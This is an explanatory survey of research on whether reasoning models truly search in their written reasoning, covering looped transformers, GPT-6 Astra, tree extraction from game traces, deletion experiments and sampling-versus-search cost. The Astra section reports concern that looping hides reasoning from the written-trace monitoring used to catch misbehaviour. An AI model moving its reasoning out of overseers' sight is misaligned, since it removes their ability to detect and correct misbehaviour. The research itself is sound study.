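The exponent also depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers added channels to carry information between loops, and fell to 0.38 with a common shortcut that trains only the last few loops. These figures are based on how well a network predicts web text, which depends a lot on stored knowledge. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which looped networks did worse on knowledge tests but as well or better on reasoning tests, so the formula may understate how much loops help with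 hard problems.

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters that uses about 2 billion of them per token. Loopie substantially outperformed ordinary models with the same training budget, including one with 30 billion parameters. Both papers' results can be true because they measure budgets differently. Schwethelm and colleagues matched the number of arithmetic operations, while Gao and colleagues matched training time. Loopie performs about 1.4 times as much arithmetic in its layers as the 30-billion-parameter model, but it makes up the time because storing fewer layers frees memory for larger batches. Its advantage therefore depends partly on the hardware.

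Loopie uses only two loops and runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, so three layers run in the order A, A, B, B, C, C. Huginn and Ouro instead finish the whole block before repeating it, in the order A, B, C, A, B, C. Gao and colleagues found that repeating each layer immediately gave better benchmark scores after long training. But this order never feeds a late layer's output back to an early layer within the same pass. A network that evaluates an option in its late layers would probably need that feedback to make its next option depend on the result. The design that takes the least compute to train may therefore be poorly suited to hidden search.

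### GPT-6 Astra

Looped networks became a public controversy in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's forthcoming model would make it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) summarises the account of an anonymous source, who said the technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra within days of the report.

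Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". As Hashim points out, he didn't deny that the model uses recurrence, but the figure limits how much it could loop. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it were 100, Astra could run up to about 200 per token. That would be enough to run a 100-layer network twice or a 50-layer one four times, which is far less than the 16-fold increase in depth that Huginn gets from 32 loops.

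Raschka calls the looping "a tiny architectural tweak". His example is Nanbeige 4.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters that runs the same 22 layers twice. Its developers found that further passes helped very little and made training much slower. Raschka also argues that looping adds computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would, and doesn't suppress written reasoning. A model that does more computation per token may need to write less.

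华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of a longer article by Raschka, suggests that Astra's reasoning is shorter because stronger models make fewer mistakes and so have less to correct. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody called Sol less interpretable because of that. This explanation is plausible, but without a version of Astra that lacks the loops, outsiders can't tell whether its reasoning is shorter because it makes fewer mistakes or because of the loops.

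The same gap makes it impossible to attribute Astra's abilities to looping. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of logic puzzles and generalisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The improvement could come from training, more efficient written reasoning or the architecture. OpenAI has published no evidence that Astra compares alternatives in its hidden layers.

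Safety researchers worry about looping because companies read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and nobody can read a hidden state in the same way. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), several said they were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until models reason entirely in hidden states.

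## Testing whether the written search determines the answer

A reasoning model may write "wait, let me try another way", work through a second option and then return to the first. This looks like deliberate search, but the model may have settled on its answer earlier, or may choose on some simpler basis than the consequences it has written out. Good results don't settle the matter, since a network can play grandmaster-level chess without working out a single reply. The written reasoning is better evidence, and researchers can examine it in four steps:

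1. Extract the tree, by listing every option the model considers in the text and everything it predicts would follow.
2. Measure the tree's depth and breadth, and check which of them goes with success.
3. Fit rival rules of choice. Each rule gets the same tree, and the best one is the rule that most often predicts what the model chose.
4. Delete parts of the reasoning, have the model answer again and count how often the answer changes.

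### Trees from games of four-in-a-row

Chen, Li and colleagues carried out all four steps in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026). They used the same 4-by-9 version of four-in-a-row that van Opheusden's team had used to study people. Each pair of the 27 models played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 9,696 full records from the other 14, which include DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

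GPT-5 read each record and wrote out its tree. Suppose a model considers playing at row 2, column 4, expects one of two replies, and also mentions row 0, column 3 without looking further ahead. The resulting tree has a breadth of two and a depth of two. A remark such as "White has a piece at (1,3)" adds nothing to the tree, because it only describes the board.

A model extracted the trees and could have made errors, so a person transcribed 140 of them by hand. The two versions agreed on the maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and on the entire tree in 75%, and the typical mismatch was a single move. The model's extraction is accurate enough for averages over thousands of records.

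The trees were shallow, with average maximum depths ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across the 14 models and a mean of 1.78. Models with larger trees tended to win more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. Since the network was the same at both settings, the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement.

When Chen and colleagues put depth and breadth into one regression, breadth predicted a model's win rate (p = 0.0025) and depth did not (p = 0.82). But the regression covered only 14 models, and depth and breadth rose together across them, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from depth.

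### Which rule explains the moves

To see how the models used their trees, the researchers scored board positions with a pattern-counting formula like the one in van Opheusden's program. They then compared four rules for turning the scores into a choice:

- The full-tree rule scores the position at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move.
- The myopic rule scores the position straight after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper.
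- The discount rule mixes the two, giving the deeper positions a weight of γ between 0 and 1.
- The no-tree rule ignores the tree and scores every legal move.

The four-in-a-row example from the first section shows how they differ. One move scores 2.3 at first glance but 0.3 after the opponent's best reply, and its rival scores 1.8. The myopic rule favours the first move and the full-tree rule favours the rival. The discount rule values the first move at

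(1 − γ) × 2.3 + γ × 0.3 = 2.3 − 2γ,

so it switches to the rival once γ exceeds 0.25.

The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable moves. On turns where only one of the two predicted the actual move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. The no-tree rule did worse than the myopic rule, so the trees carried information, but mostly about which moves the model considered. For models that considered only a few moves, the list of those moves alone predicted the choice fairly well.

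A second scoring formula weakens the result slightly. It has 15 general features, most of which count each side's pieces in every line of four squares. The myopic rule again fitted better for all 13 models, but three of them now gave deeper positions some weight (γ = 0.21, 0.23 and, for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, 0.44). The last value is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that the best model of the choices "ignores those nodes entirely".

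The myopic rule also counts the opponent's three-in-a-rows and can give them extra weight because the opponent moves next. A player who avoids leaving such threats open gets much of the benefit of looking one reply ahead without simulating any moves. Models that gave the opponent's threats more weight won more games.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A rule can predict a model's choices even if the model doesn't use that rule to choose, so Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it discussed and how far ahead it looked. The researchers removed some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model as its own finished reasoning and had it name a move immediately. The table shows how often the move changed for each model. The last column shows the results of a control, in which the researchers applied the same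 procedure to the rejected move with the longest discussion.

| Text removed | Chosen move | Rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0% to 2.1% | |
| Final decision and all discussion of the move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As above, but keeping paragraphs on the move itself | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, but also keeping paragraphs that look further ahead | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

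The written reasoning affects the decision, since removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed it. But the paragraphs about the move itself were enough to restore nearly all the original decisions, and including the deeper paragraphs raised the share restored by at most 2.1 percentage points.

This experiment can't rule out that the deeper text influenced the choice before it was deleted. A paragraph about the move itself may contain a verdict such as "this looks strong", which the model could have reached by looking ahead, and deleting the lookahead afterwards leaves that verdict in place. The experiment therefore shows only that the models no longer need the deeper text when they answer. However, if lookahead had shaped the verdicts, the fitted full-tree rule should have predicted the moves better than it did. Together, the two results are good evidence that these models chose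 mainly by shallow evaluation in this game.

### Experts, novices and models

People playing the same game seemed to look 4 to 6 moves ahead, but van Opheusden's team inferred that depth from people's moves, while Chen and colleagues measured the models' depth from the text they wrote. A model might look ahead inside its layers without writing the moves down, and a person thinking aloud might mention far fewer moves than the fitted program searches. Inferring both depths from moves alone would make the comparison fairer.

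Human novices in Collins's new games also seemed to choose on shallow grounds, looking only one step ahead. The models are odd because they write out some deeper lines of play that an expert might consider, but then choose more like a novice.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. If a model's predictions become less reliable with every move, it may have learned to give distant positions little weight, which would be sensible. Alternatively, attention may be poor at carrying values back up a tree whose parts are scattered through a long text. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers one game and mostly models from 2025.

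### Steps that affect the answer

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested single steps of mathematical reasoning, where there is no board from which to build a tree. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, had the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, because a step can seem useless only because other steps repeat its content.

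A step's score is the average size of the two effects. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are not. The score is then (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16. On one set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Some of these low-scoring steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, and the model answered from the altered numbers despite the check. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely unchanged in the model they tested.

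A step with a low score can still be useful to a search. If a model tries a method, rejects it when it fails, and then tries another, changing the numbers in the failed attempt usually won't change the failure or the final answer. But without that attempt, the model might never have tried the second method.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this problem by letting the model continue writing. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it, then compared the final answers. They excluded continuations from the first group that began with a sentence similar in meaning to the original. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including backtracking, affected the answer more than calculations did.

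When the researchers instead forced an immediate answer, calculations ranked highest. A likely reason is that the plan determines which calculations follow. Once the model has the plan, it will probably do the calculation even if a researcher removes one version of it.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first works towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. If a sentence in the model's reasoning questions the 20, comparing continuations with and without that sentence shows how far it moves the model towards 19. Forcing an answer right after the sentence might not reveal this effect.

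The main results come from one model with 14 billion parameters and ten problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They show that backtracking can redirect a model's reasoning, but not how often it does so in general. They also suggest that the four-in-a-row deletions might have shown more influence from the deeper text if the models had been allowed to continue instead of being forced to move immediately.

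The text may also help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work from Kambhampati's lab in which replacing correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text did not lower a model's performance on a formal task. A deletion experiment therefore needs a control that removes or replaces a similar amount of other text.

### Changes of mind within the reasoning

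If models search in writing, reconsidering an answer should sometimes lead them to a better one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked for this in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 solutions to competition mathematics problems from each model and had another model mark each point where the reasoning reached a possible answer. They counted the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

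More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reasoning after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also used their effort poorly, reflecting more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The percentages slightly understate the value of reflection. Confirming a right answer is useful but can't raise accuracy, so only wrong first answers leave room for improvement. If 70% of first answers are right, a gain of 3.5 points means correcting about 12% of the wrong ones. More importantly, the study counts only what follows the first answer. A model may have tried and dropped several methods before it, and the hard problems, where search should matter most, had the longest reasoning before a first answer.

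A training experiment supports this reading. The researchers trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on solutions with more reflection raised final accuracy by an average of 4.05 percentage points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers rather than later corrections.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied the announced insights themselves. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way. GPT-4o then searched more than a million records for a real change of approach, and found one in about 6.3%. In the smallest model, attempts with a change were right 2.6% of the time and attempts without one 16.4%.

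That comparison is misleading because about 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics, attempts with a change succeeded 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for attempts without one. In crosswords, attempts with a change did better, at 20.1% compared with 9.6%, but the difference was not significant when the researchers compared attempts at the same clue.

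Even the mathematics result doesn't show that changing approach does harm, because a model is more likely to change approach when an attempt is already going badly. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points, but one attempt may still have been going worse than the other before the model changed approach.

The researchers also set a stricter test for a genuine "aha" moment. Earlier versions of the model must have failed on the problem and seldom changed approach on it, and the current model must succeed more often when it changes approach than it does overall. Only 1.8% of samples passed. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o showed no consistent benefit from changing approach either, though the paper's own figures for how often R1 does so range from almost never to 5%. These results are evidence against treating "wait" as a sign of insight, but the evidence is weaker for large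 models, whose changes of approach may succeed more often.

### Wandering and systematic exploration

A model can also change course often and still search badly, by missing options or trying the same one repeatedly. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, describe a problem as a set of states, a starting state, one or more goals and the moves allowed between states. They call an exploration systematic if it meets three conditions:

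- Validity: every step follows an allowed move.
- Effectiveness: it reaches at least one goal.
- Necessity: every state it visits helps to reach a goal or to rule out a dead end.

An exploration that breaks any of these conditions counts as wandering. The researchers found eight kinds of error in the reasoning of models from 2024 and 2025.

| Class | Error | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | The model uses something outside the problem, such as a letter beyond the end of a word |
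| | Procedure omission | It skips part of the space or stops early |
| | Incorrect backtracking | It returns to the wrong earlier point |
| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | It tries the same option again |
| | Infinite self-loop | It repeats itself until the budget runs out |
| Evaluation error | State staleness | It works from facts that an earlier step has changed |
| | Execution error | It miscalculates or misreads |
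| | Unfaithful conclusion | Its answer doesn't match its own reasoning |

In the Game of 24 with the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19, before it found a solution. Another repeated the same passage 90 times and ran out of tokens.

Lu and colleagues also explain why such a searcher can look competent. Suppose the model has to make d choices between two branches, m of the possible endings are solutions, and the model keeps any given branch in view with probability q. Its chance of finding a solution is then

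1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

If q is 0.9 and there are ten solutions, the chance is 99.3% with 10 choices, 77% with 20 and 15% with 40. A benchmark with short problems would make this searcher look almost perfect. The formula overstates the chance because it treats the ten solutions as independent, whereas solutions that share an early branch are all lost if the model overlooks that branch.

The researchers then had six models list every distinct ordering of a set with repeated items. Each model found a smaller share of the orderings as their number grew. The share fell sooner for small models, but it also fell for OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

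The definition is stricter than the first section's checklist, and people would often fail it, including Amir's participants, who were plainly searching. Yet a program that tries every option in order without judging any of them would meet it. A model listing thousands of orderings may also lose its place even if its method is sound, so a falling score can reflect the length of the task more than the quality of the search.

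### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The same difficulty lies behind the best-known dispute about reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that such models fail completely once puzzles become complex enough. It used four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging blocks.

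"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better with fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size both scored zero. Near that size, the reasoning versions began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

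The position of correct solutions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning also changed with puzzle size. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early, then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found one late, after several failures. On hard puzzles, it found none and often stuck with an early mistake.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, made three main objections. First, the study marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, although those puzzles have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also points out this flaw. Second, long move lists for the Tower of Hanoi run into output limits. Third, several models wrote a correct short program to print the moves for 15 disks when Lawsen asked for one, though in only a few trials.

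Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but kept their conclusion. The output limit is a weak explanation for the remaining failures, because 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks at about ten tokens per move, and the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40.

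Small errors that add up are a better explanation. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete 255 moves without a mistake 77% of the time, but the 1,023 moves for ten disks only 36% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) relabelled the disks at random, so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and found the same collapse. The pattern of failures fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

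Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule this out by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, which didn't prevent the collapse. But that removes only the randomness of sampling, and a model can still rate a wrong move as the most probable. Still, a constant error rate can't fully explain the collapse. A model that made a mistake about once every 40 moves would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost perfectly. Its moves must have become less reliable as the stack grew.

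Models failed at about the same number of disks even when they were given the solution method and only had to carry it out. If searching for the right moves had been the obstacle, the instructions should have made a large difference. The Tower of Hanoi therefore mostly tests whether a model can follow a known procedure for a long time. *LEAD* (2026) improves on the design by supplying the strategy and requiring the model to write the resulting position after each move, which shows whether the model chose a wrong move or lost track of the position.

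River Crossing is a better test of search, and the criticism of the larger crossings doesn't explain the failures on small ones. The puzzle with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule after about four. The researchers suggest that the model had seen few examples of the puzzle in training, but a working search should have made up for that.

Evidence on later models is less complete. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, on nine adjustable puzzles and still reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi as solutions lengthen. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article gives no scores on Apple's four puzzles to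 support this. But GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 makes it hard to argue that reasoning models face a general barrier on unfamiliar puzzles, though it doesn't show whether they solve them by searching.

### What would count as strong evidence

A convincing test would start with problems where quick judgement and looking ahead lead to different choices, as in the four-in-a-row example. On most problems they lead to the same choice, so a good choice doesn't show how the model made it. The answer should also be short, such as a single move that a program can check, so that the search can be made harder without lengthening the answer.

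The researchers would then change a predicted consequence instead of deleting it, which is the written counterpart of transplanting a hidden state. If the model has written that the reply ruins its first move, they would rewrite the passage so that the reply does no damage, and let the model continue. A model that searches should return to that move. Changing a harmless reply to a damaging one should make it abandon the move, and an edit of the same length in an irrelevant line should have neither effect.

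The options a model considers next matter as well as its final choice. If the written search determines the answer, then across many continuations, a model that has just seen an option fail for a particular reason should turn to options that avoid that problem, and should stop sooner once it finds one that works.

No published study combines these tests. Bogdan's continuations come closest to showing that backtracking redirects a model, and Chen's deletions show most directly that a model can write out a consequence it doesn't need for its choice. A model whose written reasoning fails these tests could still be searching in its hidden layers. Only the developers can run these tests on the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning.

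## Comparing search with repeated sampling at the same cost

A model may use its written search to reach an answer and still waste computing time. The same time could produce many independent answers to the question, without a search tree, self-criticism or special training. Search is worthwhile only if it does better than this repeated sampling.

### The success formula

Suppose a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one right answer is therefore

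1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, 100 attempts have about an 87% chance of including at least one correct answer, and 35 attempts are enough for an even chance. This is useful only if someone or something can recognise the correct answer among the attempts.

The formula applies to a single problem, and using a benchmark's average for p overestimates how many problems repeated sampling will solve. Suppose a model solves half the problems 4% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is 2%, but 100 attempts per problem solve only about 49% of the problems.

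Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured how many problems had at least one right answer. They call this share coverage, and other papers call it pass@k. To estimate it, researchers draw N answers, count the C right ones and work out how often k answers picked from the N would all be wrong:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to pick k of the N − C wrong answers) / (ways to pick k of all N).

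With ten answers, two of them right, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

On a benchmark of real software faults, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% in 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. A model with only 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of competition mathematics problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. On competitive programming, every model in the same family still scored zero, because extra attempts don't help when the chance of success on each attempt is practically zero.

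Sampling a cheap model several times can also fix more faults than asking an expensive model once. With five attempts per fault, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of faults for $10.80 in total. With one attempt per fault, GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

Counting tokens is only a rough way to equalise costs, because attention makes each token more expensive as the text before it grows. Brown and colleagues estimate the arithmetic per token as

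2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × vector length × tokens so far).

For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the second term equals the first after about 30,000 tokens. One very long search therefore takes more computation than many short answers of the same total length. A tree program's overhead comes instead from repeatedly sending partial solutions back to the model, which could take about 275 requests for one Game of 24 puzzle.

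### Choosing among the answers

When no checker exists, the usual method is to take the most common answer. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters found a right answer within 100 attempts for 82.9% of competition mathematics problems, and within 10,000 for 98.4%. But the accuracy of voting and trained verifiers barely improved over the same range, with the largest gain being from 40.5% to 41.4%.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of a vote approaches a limit set by the model's probabilities. With enough votes, the model's most probable answer always wins. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. If no single wrong answer exceeds 10%, the right answer wins with the same 30%. A right answer that appears 2% of the time will turn up in most batches of 100 but almost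 never win the vote.

### What catching a mistake early can save

Independent attempts waste computation when many steps must all be right, as in the dead-end example from Azarmehr and colleagues. A milder case is a problem with 20 steps, each of which the model gets right 80% of the time. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so one success takes about 87 attempts on average, or some 1,730 steps.

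Now suppose a checker catches every wrong step immediately and the model tries that step again. Each step takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries on average, so the whole solution takes about 25 tries. The search would use less compute than sampling even if every check took as much compute as generating 60 steps.

The saving shrinks quickly as problems get shorter. With five steps, a whole attempt succeeds 33% of the time, so sampling needs about 15 steps and the search about six. If a check takes twice as much compute as a step, the search uses more compute than sampling.

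The comparison also depends on the checker's mistakes. If the checker misses one wrong step in ten, the solution is right only 61% of the time. If it instead catches every error but rejects one right step in five, the solution is always right and takes 31 steps instead of 25. In a long chain, missed errors do far more damage than false alarms. All these figures assume that a second try at a step is independent of the first, which is too optimistic when the model lacks a fact it needs.

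### When self-criticism makes search efficient

A model searching in its own text has no such checker, and often notices a mistake only after finishing an attempt. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) proves theorems about a mathematical model of this case, in which each failed attempt stays in the text and a reflection marks one of its steps as wrong. Each mark lowers that step's relative probability by the same factor in later attempts.

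Suppose the model prefers a wrong step to the right one by 90% to 10%, and each mark halves the wrong step's probability relative to the right one's. After four marks, the odds of the wrong step have fallen from 9:1 to 9:16, so the model picks the right step 64% of the time.

What matters is where the marks fall. If the reflection finds the earliest mistake often enough, the number of attempts needed is at most about

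nWm + (nW / rη) × log(1/γ) + (1/r²) × log(1/δ),

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of steps and W the number of options at each. The model may need to meet the same mistake m times before it can locate it, and then does so with probability r. Each mark has strength η, the right next step always has a probability of at least γ, and δ is the chance of failure that the user will accept.

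This bound is polynomial in n, and doubling the number of steps roughly doubles it. With independent attempts, doubling the number of steps squares the number of attempts needed. In the example with 80% accuracy per step, going from 20 steps to 40 raises the number of attempts from 87 to about 7,500.

The same example shows that finding the first mistake late still saves most of the steps. Suppose the model finishes each attempt, finds its first wrong step and resumes just before it. It makes five such mistakes on average, so it needs about six attempts. Most of these start partway through, so it writes about 73 steps in all. That is more than the 25 needed when each mistake is caught immediately, but far fewer than the 1,730 needed when every attempt starts from the beginning.

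Detecting mistakes only in late steps gives no such gain. If the first step is wrong, every continuation fails, and ruling out one ending leaves all the others. Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflections on an n-step solution mark only steps in the second half until none there are left to eliminate, the chance of choosing the right first step stays at its starting value for at least 2^(n/2) attempts. That is about 1,000 attempts for 20 steps and a million for 40. The proof assumes that every wrong beginning has at least two possible continuations at each step. Wolf and colleagues also show that endorsing a wrong step lowers the chance of success, so rejecting steps is a safer way for a model to improve than endorsing them.

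The favourable theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The model gives the right next step some reasonable probability at every point.
- It can locate the earliest mistake after meeting it a few times.
- It becomes less likely to repeat a step it has marked as wrong.
- It never resumes from a point that lies beyond such a step.

The last assumption often fails. Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models return to approaches they have already rejected, and they attribute many failures to these loops. The theorem counts attempts until a correct solution appears, so, like the sampling formula, it assumes that the search will recognize that solution and stop. Counting attempts also ignores the extra computation each new one takes because the model has a longer text to read.

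In their first experiment, they planted one error in a chain of arithmetic or algebra and asked a 4-billion-parameter model to find the earliest wrong step. The model often found the exact step and occasionally chose a later one. This result probably overstates how well the model finds errors, because the error was planted.

The second study used the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers cut the model's reasoning about every 1,000 tokens, had it continue from each cut, and measured how often it reached the right answer. In successful attempts, this rate generally climbed towards 100%, with some reversals. In failed attempts, it fluctuated but stayed low. Most self-corrections changed the rate little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

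This agrees with the theory but is only a weak test of it, because the success rate of an attempt that ends in a right answer has to approach 100% by the end, whether the model searched or simply calculated. A direct test would have compared long reasoning with independent attempts using the same total amount of computation.

### Search guided by a verifier

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared repeated sampling with a search program at equal compute. It tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics problems, using a verifier that scored each step. One method drew N complete answers and chose among them by the verifier's scores. Beam search applied the scores after every step. A third method, lookahead, generated up to three further steps before scoring each candidate, and the researchers counted this extra text toward its compute budget.

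With small budgets, beam search did much better than sampling. With larger budgets, up to 256 answers, it lost its lead and often did worse than sampling. Lookahead search generally did worst with the same compute, although it simulated the most. This is probably because a stronger search is also better at finding solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Some top-scoring solutions ended in repetitive filler, and others were only one or two steps long.

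The better method depended heavily on how hard the problem was. The researchers sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the third and fourth, it consistently beat sampling, and on the fifth, no method helped much. Picking the best method for each level nearly matched ordinary sampling while using a quarter of the computation, 16 answers instead of 64. But that figure leaves out the computation used to sort the problems, which took 2,048 answers to each.

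The researchers also trained a model to revise its answers in sequence. It turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, so they used voting or a verifier to choose an answer from the whole sequence instead of taking the last one. With this selection step, revising narrowly beat independent sampling. Revision alone worked best on easy problems, and a mix of independent attempts and revisions worked best on hard ones. The model and verifier are long out of date, but how search, problem difficulty and an imperfect evaluator interact doesn't depend on their age.

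### Backtracking in two puzzles

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* avoided verifier mistakes by using puzzles whose solutions are trivial to check. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on Countdown with four numbers and on hard Sudoku. Some networks learned to write out a depth-first search, including its dead ends, while others learned only correct solutions and made many independent attempts. With the same amount of computation, independent attempts did better on Countdown and backtracking did better on Sudoku.

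Solution length partly explains the difference. A Countdown solution has three steps, while these Sudoku grids had about 60 empty cells. At 80% accuracy per step, a whole attempt would succeed 51% of the time over three steps and about 1.5 times in a million over 60. Real Sudoku steps aren't equally hard, but longer solutions would still succeed less often.

The rest comes from the search that the networks learned to imitate. The search used to write the Countdown examples solved only 57% of the puzzles, and the network trained on them failed on the same puzzles. Enlarging it from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help. The network trained only on solutions could learn better shortcuts, and usually needed fewer than ten attempts. When the last search step was left out of the examples, so that the network had to compute it without writing it out, backtracking did about as well as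 repeated sampling.

After reinforcement learning, the backtracking network solved nearly 70% of new Countdown puzzles, well above the rate of the search it had learned from. The other network became much better at its first attempt, solving just over 40% of the puzzles, but before reinforcement learning it could already solve all of those within 64 attempts. Its answers also became so similar that further attempts added little.

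The Countdown result is therefore stronger evidence against imitating a mediocre search than against backtracking. The way compute is counted also favours short answers more than it would in a large model, because attention makes up a larger share of the computation in a very small network.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

The second Countdown network is one case in a wider dispute over whether training does more than make a model's existing solutions more likely. If it doesn't, the untrained model should solve the same problems given enough samples.

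Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

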